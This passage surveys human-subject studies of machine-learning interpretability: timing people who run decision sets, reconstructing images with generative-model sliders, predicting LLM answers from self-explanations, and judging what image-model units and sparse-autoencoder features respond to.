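An operation count gives every step equal weight, but some steps take people much longer than others. A group at Harvard and Google measured these differences in two sets of experiments, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Both used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The researchers wrote the rules and presented them as the food preferences or medical treatments of aliens, with a new alien for each question, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. For example, under one rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding while the sun shines, wants either spices or vegetables with grains.

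Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people and gave them only one task, which was to verify whether a recommended meal or drug fitted the rules. Lage and colleagues recruited another 900 and used three tasks:

- **Simulate:** given the rules and some facts about the alien, choose a meal that the rules recommend.
- **Verify:** decide whether a recommendation that is already on the screen fits the rules.
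- **Judge a change:** decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation suits it.

When people choose a meal, they are simply reproducing the model's output, and the other two tasks build on this one. The researchers made the rules more complex by adding lines or lengthening the outputs, by repeating the same condition in more lines, and by introducing new concepts. A loan rule with a new concept might approve anyone with "stable work" and define that term in another line as three years in the job or a public-sector contract.

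The table shows how many seconds each addition cost. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions of each experiment.

| Addition to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues (verifying only) | Lage and colleagues (all three tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more item in each output | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
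| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

New concepts slowed participants the most in both studies. Repeated conditions had little effect, and in the later study that effect was not statistically significant. Lage and colleagues note that designers of decision sets have worked hard to avoid repeating conditions, and suggest that they focus more on length and new concepts. The advice is reasonable, but part of the difference comes from the experiment's design, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer, while a repeated condition only gave them more lines to scan.

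People were faster when a concept's definition was written out wherever it was needed than when the concept was given a name, by 12 to 15 seconds in the earlier study and 8 to 13 seconds in the later one. The researchers had expected names to save time. Readers have to look up a name on another line, which may be slower than reading one long line. The result might not hold for terms people already know, such as "stable work" for a loan officer.

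None of these additions significantly affected accuracy in the later study. The researchers had told participants to prioritise accuracy over speed, and they think this is why the extra difficulty showed up in response times instead. Reporting only accuracy would have left out nearly everything these experiments found. The researchers analysed only the 367 of 900 participants who had passed a set of practice questions.

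Judging a change took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulating and led to more mistakes. In the study by Slack and colleagues, participants answered the "what if" question faster, probably because they had just run the model on the original input and could see their work. The people judging alien meals had a new case each time, so they probably had to work through the rules before they could think about the change.

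A model's layout, as well as its content, affects how well people can use it. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011, *Decision Support Systems*) ran an experiment comparing decision tables, decision trees, rules that test one input at a time, and "oblique" rules that test a weighted combination of inputs, as the loan formula does. Participants used the models to classify cases, checked statements against them, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with any other format.

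In a decision table of this kind, exactly one entry applies to each case, so the reader only has to find it. Finding it gets harder as models grow, since ten yes-or-no conditions can require as many as 1,024 entries. Piltaver and colleagues add that the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats, so the results may not apply to people who work with trees or rules every day.

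### Choosing a model by how fast people can run it

Researchers can also use response times to decide which model to adopt. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained 500 decision trees on each of several datasets, all of them above a set level of accuracy, and then looked for the one that people could run fastest. They scored a tree on each input as follows:

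score = longest time allowed − average time people took to find the tree's output

A tree's overall score is its average over a sample of inputs. Testing all 500 trees on people would have cost too much, so the researchers tested one at a time. After each test, they used a statistical model to estimate the response times for the remaining trees from those of similar trees, and to choose a promising one to test next.

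They ran ten rounds of this search on census records with seven machine learning researchers, and ten on mushroom data with nine. Response times tended to fall as the search went on, although the differences were not statistically significant. Practice could also have made people faster, but when one person took the same quiz ten times as a check, that person sped up by only about two seconds.

On the mushroom data, the search moved towards trees with few nodes and short paths. On the census data, it moved towards trees that used few inputs. The search program had only response times and no information about these properties. If the pattern is real, no single count can be a proxy for human effort on every dataset. But the evidence comes from one search per dataset and a handful of people.

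The researchers had hoped to use Amazon Mechanical Turk but gave up after a pilot. On one tree, 33 people took an average of 31.6 seconds per question, and on another with longer paths, 24 people took 30.9 seconds. The margins of error were several times larger than the difference between these averages, and one full search with samples of this size would have cost around $1,000. Having the same few people test every tree made the times much less noisy.

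The score also doesn't account for mistakes, so a tree that led people to quick wrong answers would score well. This probably mattered little here, because participants answered correctly more than 85% of the time on every tree.

### Working a model's controls

Some models are too complex to calculate by hand but have only a few controls. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied generative models that turn a short list of internal numbers, called dimensions, into an image. In their interactive reconstruction task, each dimension has a slider or a set of buttons. Participants see the model's current image next to a target image and adjust the controls until the two match closely enough. They may skip to the next target after trying for 30 or 45 seconds, depending on the images.

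The task should be easy when each slider changes one recognisable property, such as a shape's size. Researchers call such a model disentangled. In an entangled model, one slider might change size, position and rotation at once.

The researchers recorded how often people completed a target, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how difficult they found the task. They also added up the mismatch between image and target over the whole attempt, so someone who moves directly toward the target gets a lower error than someone who takes a roundabout route.

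To test whether the task measures understanding, the researchers needed models whose interpretability they already knew. They built disentangled models of simple shapes and of wavy lines, with one control for each property they had used to generate the data. They compared these with an autoencoder, a network that learns its own dimensions and tends to entangle the properties, and with a variational autoencoder, which partly separates them. Fifteen people worked with each set of models. No such ground truth exists for handwritten digits, so the researchers compared several trained models, with a separate group of fifteen people for each. They expected a semi-supervised model to do best because they had trained it to separate the digit from the handwriting style.

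| Images | Model | Targets completed | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Total error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder (entangled) | 15% | 6.9 | 56 |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 51% | 6.2 | 60 |
| Shapes | Disentangled by design | 75% | 4.2 | 24 |
| Wavy lines | Autoencoder (entangled) | 34% | 5.9 | 164 |
| Wavy lines | Variational autoencoder | 63% | 4.1 | 60 |
| Wavy lines | Disentangled by design | 83% | 4.0 | 52 |
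| Digits | Autoencoder (entangled) | 38% | 5.6 | 16 |
| Digits | Semi-supervised | 73% | 3.4 | 6 |

People completed far more targets with the disentangled models on all three kinds of image. Total errors can be compared only between models of the same kind of image.

Ross and colleagues also tried two simpler tasks modelled on earlier user studies. Participants saw one image and guessed whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high, using example images arranged either in three groups or in rows that showed the dimension changing step by step. Neither task clearly separated the models. On the wavy lines with grouped examples, people even scored higher with the entangled autoencoder (81%) than with the disentangled model (65%).

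One problem was that people could match pictures by eye without thinking about what the dimension meant. Some questions were also nearly impossible even for someone who understood the model perfectly, because a shape that has turned almost full circle looks the same as one that has barely turned, yet the correct answer was "high" for the first and "low" for the second. People could watch the shape turn when they had a slider.

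Someone can complete a reconstruction without understanding the controls by nudging each slider and seeing if the match improves. Students who thought aloud during the task said they fell back on this with entangled models. With disentangled models, they worked out what the sliders did and then immediately moved them in the right direction. The researchers also considered whether some models were easier only because they could produce fewer images, leaving less to search. The results for wavy lines don't fit that explanation, because the disentangled model could produce every line in the data exactly and still had the highest completion rate.

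The match score has to reflect how similar the images look to people, and for the digits it often didn't. Eight of the ten students complained that two images could look alike while the displayed match stayed low. A poor score on this task can therefore come from a badly chosen similarity measure as well as from a confusing model.

### Models too large to run

A person can reproduce a model's output by doing all of its calculations only if the model is very small. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about a billion multiplications to produce each word or piece of a word. A person who did one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 32 years to produce a single word or piece of a word.

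One way around this is to have people run a simpler model that imitates the large one. Lage and colleagues describe how to do this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, though they tried it only in computer simulations. Their program fits a small decision tree to the network's behaviour around one input, and participants would run the tree. The tree has to match the network on at least 90% of nearby cases, so even someone who runs it perfectly could be wrong about one nearby case in ten, and would learn little about inputs further away. If the network gives the same output for everything near an input, the tree has nothing to separate, and the method gives the best possible score. A network could therefore look more interpretable because few inputs lie close to the point where its output changes.

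Giving people controls avoids the need for a stand-in, because every slider movement runs the real model. But it works only with a few controls. When Ross and colleagues went from five dimensions to ten on the handwritten digits, the typical participant using the entangled autoencoder went from completing three of seven targets to one. The true drop was probably larger, because the researchers excluded anyone who completed none, which removed more than half of those who tried the ten-dimension version. With the semi-supervised model, the typical participant went from five targets to six. Ross and colleagues suggest letting people label or group the controls of larger models, but they suspect that nobody could understand a model with a hundred dimensions unless only a few of them matter at a time.

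## Anticipating how the output changes when the input changes

Someone who can't run a large model by hand may still know how a particular change to the input would affect the output. Counterfactual simulation tests for this knowledge in two ways.

In the first, the researcher edits the input and the participant predicts the new output. If the refused loan applicant had missed no payments, for example, the score would rise from 8 to 12, so the right answer would be "approve".

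In the second form, the participant edits the input. They might be asked to change one thing about the refused applicant so that the model approves the loan. Removing the missed payment works, but so does adding a year in the job (a score of 11) or moving up one income band (a score of exactly 10). A participant can therefore succeed by knowing just one factor that affects the model's decision, whereas a researcher who chooses the edits can ask about all three.

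Researchers can usually leave the explanation on the screen without revealing the answer, because it explains the output for the original input. The refused applicant's attributions of +6, +6 and −4 give only the original score, so the participant still has to work out how removing the −4 would change it. The attributions also don't include the pass mark of 10, which the participant must have learned from other decisions.

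### Choosing the edits

If only four of twenty edits to the refused application lead to approval, a participant who answers "refuse" every time scores 80%. This is why Hase and Bansal, like Slack and colleagues, made half of their edits change the output.

Balanced edits can still fail to test the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues also criticise edits that insert random words, because these produce inputs unlike anything the model would normally receive. They instead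 chose real records that differed from the original in at most two attributes. For the loan model, that could mean finding another applicant in income band 3 with two years in the job but no missed payments.

### Editing reviews to sway a classifier

Arora and colleagues used the second form of the task. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, which people can do with only about 60% accuracy, so participants had little prior knowledge to rely on. One model was a logistic regression that gave each word a weight, and the other was BERT, a neural network for processing text. Both classified nearly 90% of reviews correctly.

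For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence and, if possible, change its output. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. Their edits couldn't change the experience the review described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add a complaint about the staff.

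The 173 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. They earned $20, plus 20 cents for every output they flipped. There were about 25 people in each of seven groups. Two groups had no explanations and served as controls, one for each model. The other groups saw highlighted words during training but not during the test:

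- For the logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's actual word weights.
- For BERT, they came from LIME, from integrated gradients (another attribution method), or from a "student", a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT.
- One BERT group saw the student's highlights and also a list of cue words, the 20 words that the student associated most strongly with each class.

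The table shows how often people flipped the output and how far they lowered the model's confidence in the test. A dagger (†) marks results that differ clearly from the control for the same model.

| Model and aid in training | Flipped in training | Flipped in test | Drop in confidence in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no aid | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 36.7% † | 16.0% | 8.9 |
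| BERT, no aid | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 23.6% † | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 32.2% † | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and cue words | 40.6% † | 31.6% † | 23.6 † |

While the aids were on the screen, most of them helped people, but only the combination with cue words clearly helped after the researchers removed it. Arora and colleagues also describe the 3-point advantage from the logistic regression's weights as significant, but their estimate of that effect ranges from −0.2 to 6.0 points, so it could be zero.

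LIME didn't help even in training, even though people paid attention to its highlights. In 67% of cases, the first word they replaced in a review was among the 20% that LIME had highlighted most strongly. But those edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the student model.

Yet even the people with cue words guessed BERT's output correctly only 55.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for people with no aid. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and outputs without knowing how the model combines them. Similarly, someone who knows only that missed payments count against an applicant could improve many loan applications and still not know which ones the model will approve.

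Editing can therefore reveal partial knowledge that guessing misses. But people can also do well at it by memorising useful words. Around 18% of the insertions that the cue word group made during the test contained a cue word, about the same share as when they could see the list. Trial and error also helped, because participants could watch the model's confidence change with every edit. People with no aid still flipped 12% to 15% of the test reviews.

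### Precision and generality

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which often contain general claims that people will apply to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted counterfactual simulation to test such claims. In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered no.

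The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and explain their answers. Language models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation. People recruited on Mechanical Turk decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each new question, and the researchers compared these inferences with the model's actual answers. They calculated two scores:

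precision = inferences that match the model's answers ÷ all inferences drawn

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions for which people drew an inference

Suppose the bank explains the refused application by saying "we refuse applicants who have missed a payment", and a participant applies this rule to five other applicants.

| Income band | Years in job | Missed payments | Inference from the explanation | Model's score and output |
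|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Refuse | 4, refuse |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Refuse | 3, refuse |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Refuse | 7, refuse |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Refuse | 18, approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | None | 5, refuse |

The explanation implies nothing about the last applicant, so that row doesn't count. Three of the other four inferences are right, which gives a precision of 75%. If the average similarity between pairs of these four applicants is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the generality is 0.6. The bank could get perfect precision by saying only that it refuses people in income band 3 with two years in the job and one missed payment, but the generality would be close to zero, because the explanation would cover only nearly identical applicants. Precision alone would favour the narrower explanation, as it does with anchors.

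People sometimes disagree about what an explanation implies. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which lives longer. Some annotators thought it implied an answer about whether turtles outlive sharks, since they could compare those lifespans too, while others thought it didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to judge whether the answer followed logically from the explanation, and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Three people judged each question, and their agreement was moderate.

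GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%, and GPT-4's had 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. A coin toss would score 50%. These figures leave out the roughly 40% of new questions for which people could draw no inference. In the version published in 2024, Chen and colleagues added explanations that people had written for their own answers. Those reached 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain GPT-4's lower score.

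To check the measure, the researchers made the models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision dropped from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a thoroughly misleading explanation. People's ratings of how correct and coherent an explanation seemed barely correlated with its precision (0.01), though the raters agreed with one another to some extent (0.39). Precision was also unrelated to generality.

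Mayne and colleagues point out that the study has no control condition in which people predict the answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person could often have predicted their answers. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) similarly points out that it is hard to ensure that people use the explanation rather than their knowledge of the world. This problem affects the comparison between GPT-4 and human explanations less than it affects the raw figure of about 80%.

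The same problem is worse when the model writes a longer text. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, broke each explanation into separate points and had people check how many of them appeared in the model's output for a new input. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 when the model summarised news stories and 0.51 to 0.59 when it gave medical suggestions. They conclude that the explanations reliably showed people how the model behaves for news but not for medicine. However, one of their sample explanations for news is that a summary should include the key event, which a reader could have predicted without the explanation because almost any competent summary does this.

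### More confidence, but hardly more accuracy

Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth added the missing control in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They used the same collection of yes-or-no questions as Chen and colleagues. Their 28 volunteers were all university students, most of whom used language models regularly. In the first round, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction and had to choose yes or no even if unsure.

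The study covered 50 original questions, each with seven edited versions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote one version each. The researchers produced the other four by more systematic methods:

- **Reversed premise:** a question about the king of France becomes one about what would happen if France had a president instead.
- **Added fact:** a question about whether an animal is a good pet now mentions that it is a large wild tiger.
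- **Replaced word:** a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car becomes one about a sports car.
- **Changed strength:** "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

The table shows the share of follow-up questions for which people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer, and how often each kind of edit changed a model's answer. Hong and Roth calculated the second figure over a larger set of questions, so it may differ for the 50 used here.

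| Edited question | Edits that changed the answer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed premise | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| Added fact | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Changed strength | 40% | 82% | 84% |
| All | 46% | 61.4% | 63.4% |

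Accuracy was only 2 percentage points higher with explanations, or about seven of the 350 follow-up questions. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, or to practice, since the round with explanations always came second. The human results are therefore too weak to support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people predict the model's answers. Yet people's average confidence that they could predict GPT-4 rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

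The kind of edit affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. They did worse than a coin toss when the edit reversed a premise, and best on the three kinds of edit that changed the answer least often. For those three, repeating the original answer would have been right about 60% to 65% of the time, and some participants wrote that they had done this.

Participants' notes suggest that explanations can help people predict the model's answer, but help less when the edit changes something the explanation didn't address. One participant read in an explanation that US schools provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict the answer to a follow-up about guaranteed lunches. Explanations could also distract people. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model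 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

### People compared with language-model judges

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. GPT-4.1 predicted more answers correctly without explanations, so it had less room to improve.

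These gains are much larger than the 2 points for people, but the scores aren't comparable because the judges could decline to answer, which counted as a mistake, while people had to guess. The next table shows how much this difference affects the scores for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, using the follow-up questions GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | Explanation | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Accuracy on all questions |
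|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | No | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| Weaker | Yes | 91% | 88% | 81% |
| Stronger | No | 77% | 86% | 66% |
| Stronger | Yes | 92% | 88% | 81% |

The explanations mostly led the judges to answer more often. If both judges had guessed at random whenever they declined to answer, the weaker judge's gain would fall from 33 points to about 16, and the stronger judge's from 15 to about 7. These gains are still larger than people's, so explanations that help a language model predict another model may help a human reader much less. With or without explanations, the judges' predictions matched people's on only about 60% of the questions they had in common, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

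Hong and Roth also measured anchoring, which is predicting that the model will repeat its original answer, but only in the judges. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, the judges predicted the same answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often after seeing an explanation. The change was much smaller for the four systematic kinds of edit. Hong and Roth regard the reduction as an improvement, arguing that repeating a wrong answer is clearly undesirable. That doesn't quite follow. The judges were supposed to predict GPT-4's answer, and a model that is wrong about one question may well be wrong about a similar one, so less anchoring is an improvement only when the model's answer changes.

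### How an unfaithful explanation can help

Hong and Roth explicitly avoid concluding that an explanation describes how a model works just because it helps people predict the model's output.

An explanation contains information about the subject as well as the model. Someone who learns about pork in Morocco from one model's explanation learns something that would help them predict any well-informed model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a language model as the predictor and found that one model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18. Mayne and colleagues, who also used language models as predictors, found that most of the improvement remained when they replaced a model's explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. A study with people could use the same replacement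 as a control, to separate what readers learn about the model from what they learn about the subject.

A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee better predictions. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but no human reader could use it to predict anything. The same explanation can also help one reader and mislead another. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weaker simulated readers but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made specific claims that were often wrong.

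An explanation can cite the wrong reason and still lead to good predictions if the wrong reason and the real one usually occur together. Suppose a bank's model refuses people from certain postcodes, while its explanations cite missed payments, and people in those postcodes miss more payments than others. A participant who believes the explanations will predict most decisions about new applicants correctly. To expose the mistake, a researcher has to separate the two reasons. For example, if the researcher removes the missed payments from a refused application and leaves the postcode unchanged, the participant will predict approval but the model will still refuse.

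## Predicting what a neuron or feature responds to

Researchers can also use prediction tasks to test whether people understand one part of a model. Someone who knows what a part responds to should be able to tell which new inputs will activate it.

### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

An early test of this kind used topic models, programs that find recurring themes in a large collection of documents. Each topic is an unnamed list of words with probabilities, so readers have to work out the theme from the most probable words. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could see a theme in these lists.

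In the word intrusion test, participants try to pick the intruder from six words shown in random order. Five are the most probable words in a topic, and the intruder is improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". The score is the share of participants who pick the intruder, so guessing would give about 17%.

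One topic included the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis", although the model had put it in the topic. The topic therefore scored 12.5% at most, which is worse than guessing. The researchers could see from the answers which word didn't fit.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that was usually best at predicting the words in new documents did worst with human participants. It also did worst in a second test, in which participants read the beginning of an article and picked out which of four topics the model had not assigned to it. Choosing a model by the usual statistical score would often have produced less readable topics. The test itself may explain part of the gap, however. The model that did worst accounts for topics that tend to occur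 together, and the researchers note that an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot.

### Choosing between two images

A neural network consists of layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before it into a single number, its activation. In many image-processing networks, a group of neurons detects the same pattern in different parts of an image, and researchers usually treat the group as one unit. A unit that responds to dogs' eyes, for example, has a high activation for photographs that show dogs' eyes.

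Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a forced-choice test for such units. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appear between them, and participants pick the one they think activates the unit. Guessing would score 50%.

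The researchers evaluated feature visualisation, a popular technique in which a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image activates the unit as strongly as possible. The ten participants, all familiar with this type of network, chose correctly 82% of the time with these synthetic images as references and 92% with ordinary photographs, which were meant to be the baseline. Supporters of the technique had believed that the synthetic images isolate exactly what a unit responds to. Without any reference images, participants did little better than guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again helped more than synthetic images, and experts did no better than lay people.

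Borowski and colleagues made the test as easy as they could by using images with extreme activations. Even so, the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't tell how. A few participants said they had looked at the images that activate the unit least, recognised one of the two new photographs as belonging with them, and picked the other.

A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), turned the test into a form of counterfactual simulation. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and picked the one they thought would activate the unit more strongly. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

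Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic reference images, and just as often with photographs. A control group that saw no reference images was right 60% of the time, so the images added only about 7 percentage points. Always picking the copy whose main object was less covered would have been right 63% of the time.

### No progress across nine models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether image models' units have become easier to understand as the models have become much larger and more accurate. They ran the forced-choice test on nine models. The smallest, GoogLeNet, was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters (learned numbers), while the largest had 89 million. Some models had learned from about one million images, and others from 400 million. The researchers picked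 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit.

With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all the models. They scored no higher on models with more parameters or more training images, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did on all seven models for which researchers made them.

The 80% figure also depends on using extreme images. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The researchers take this as a sign that people understand little of a unit's overall behaviour. That seems right, but in a collection of about 1.3 million images, some 13,000 activate the unit more strongly than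 an image at the 99th percentile, so the pattern may be much fainter in the new photographs. A unit that was easy in the original test wasn't necessarily easy in the harder one, so a high score on extreme images is a poor guide to how well people would do on more ordinary ones.

### Answering by elimination

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants described a way to choose the right photograph without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if the images that activate the unit least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the answer must be the other photograph.

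In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much people gain from such shortcuts. They reran the test for two models from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Those images give little information about what activates the unit, so participants who relied only on them should have scored about 50%. The table compares the new scores with the original ones, and its last two rows show two ways of correcting the original scores.

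| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 83% | 80% |
| Control, with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Original score minus control score | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Both control scores, from 62 participants for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32, are significantly above 50%. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the original test, but lower after Colin and colleagues subtracted the control scores.

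Although the inflated chance level is well established, the new ranking is uncertain. People could gain at most 40 points over the control score for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32, and their actual gains were nearly equal as a share of those maximums. The 3.4-point difference between the gains also has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, by a rough calculation from the number of trials, so the two models may well be equally interpretable. The control does show that researchers can't rank models by raw scores on this test, because the shortcut helps more with some models than with others.

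Researchers use the test to find out whether people know what activates a unit. People can succeed by elimination without knowing this, although knowing what a unit does not respond to is part of understanding it.

### Splitting neurons into features

Colin and colleagues also object to testing single neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network learns more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. The invented example below has two neurons and three features.

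| What the image shows | Activation of neuron A | Activation of neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| A dog's ear | 5 | 0 |
| A wheel | 0 | 5 |
| Corn | 5 | 5 |

Neuron A responds to ears and corn, so someone who studies the images that activate it most will see no single theme. But the two neurons together distinguish the three things, because only corn activates both.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that researchers train to find such combinations, and which they also use to look for faults in a model. It approximates the activity of all the neurons in a layer as a sum:

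activity ≈ strength 1 × feature 1 + strength 2 × feature 2 + …

Each feature is a pattern of activity across the neurons, such as (1, 1) for corn. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the original activity as accurately as possible while using only a few features at a time. The autoencoder could reproduce the activity (5, 5) with ear and wheel at strength 5 each, or with corn alone at strength 5. Training favours corn alone because it uses fewer features. That would be a mistake if the photograph showed a dog's ear beside a wheel, so the method depends on most features being absent from most images.

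Researchers hope that each feature will represent one thing, but training doesn't guarantee it. Which features an autoencoder learns also depends partly on its random starting point. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different starting point, 50% to 84% of the original features had a close match in the second. Leaving out the unmatched features changed no model's score on their main test by more than 3.3 points, so this instability probably doesn't explain their results.

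### Clicking on a feature and describing it

To replace the forced choice, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without a wrong option to eliminate. In both, participants see a synthetic image that activates a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps showing where in each photograph the feature is active. They then do one of the following:

- **Click:** look at a new photograph and click where the feature should be active.
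- **Describe:** write a short description of what the feature represents, and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

The researchers took 559 photographs of different kinds of things and, for each one, tested the three features that mattered most to the model's classification. This avoids testing people on features that hardly affect the output. The design gave 1,677 click trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different features. The researchers recruited about 440 people online, of whom 377 passed the quality checks.

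A click scores higher when it lands where the feature is more active. To calculate the score, let *p* be the share of the photograph's pixels that are no more active than the clicked pixel, and let *m* be the share that are no more active than the photograph's average.

if *p* is less than *m*: score = 0.5 × *p* ÷ *m*

otherwise: score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels have below-average activity (*m* = 0.8). A click on a pixel at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.2 = 0.875. A click at the 40th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A click on a pixel of exactly average activity always scores 0.5.

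Random clicking averages 0.5 only when half of the pixels are below the average, but Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for every feature. With *m* = 0.8, random clicking averages 0.35, so scores for different features are not quite on the same scale. The study also had no control group that clicked without seeing the explanation. Such a group would have given a firmer baseline, because people may do well just by clicking on the main object.

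A feature has no single right description, so the researchers used other AI models to calculate two scores. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the most active parts of the nine photographs. Descriptions of other features have a plausibility score of about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The table gives each model's median scores on the tasks, and people's confidence in their descriptions. All the models are vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. The last four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data to serve many purposes.

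| Model | Training data | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 0.803 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.860 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.710 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
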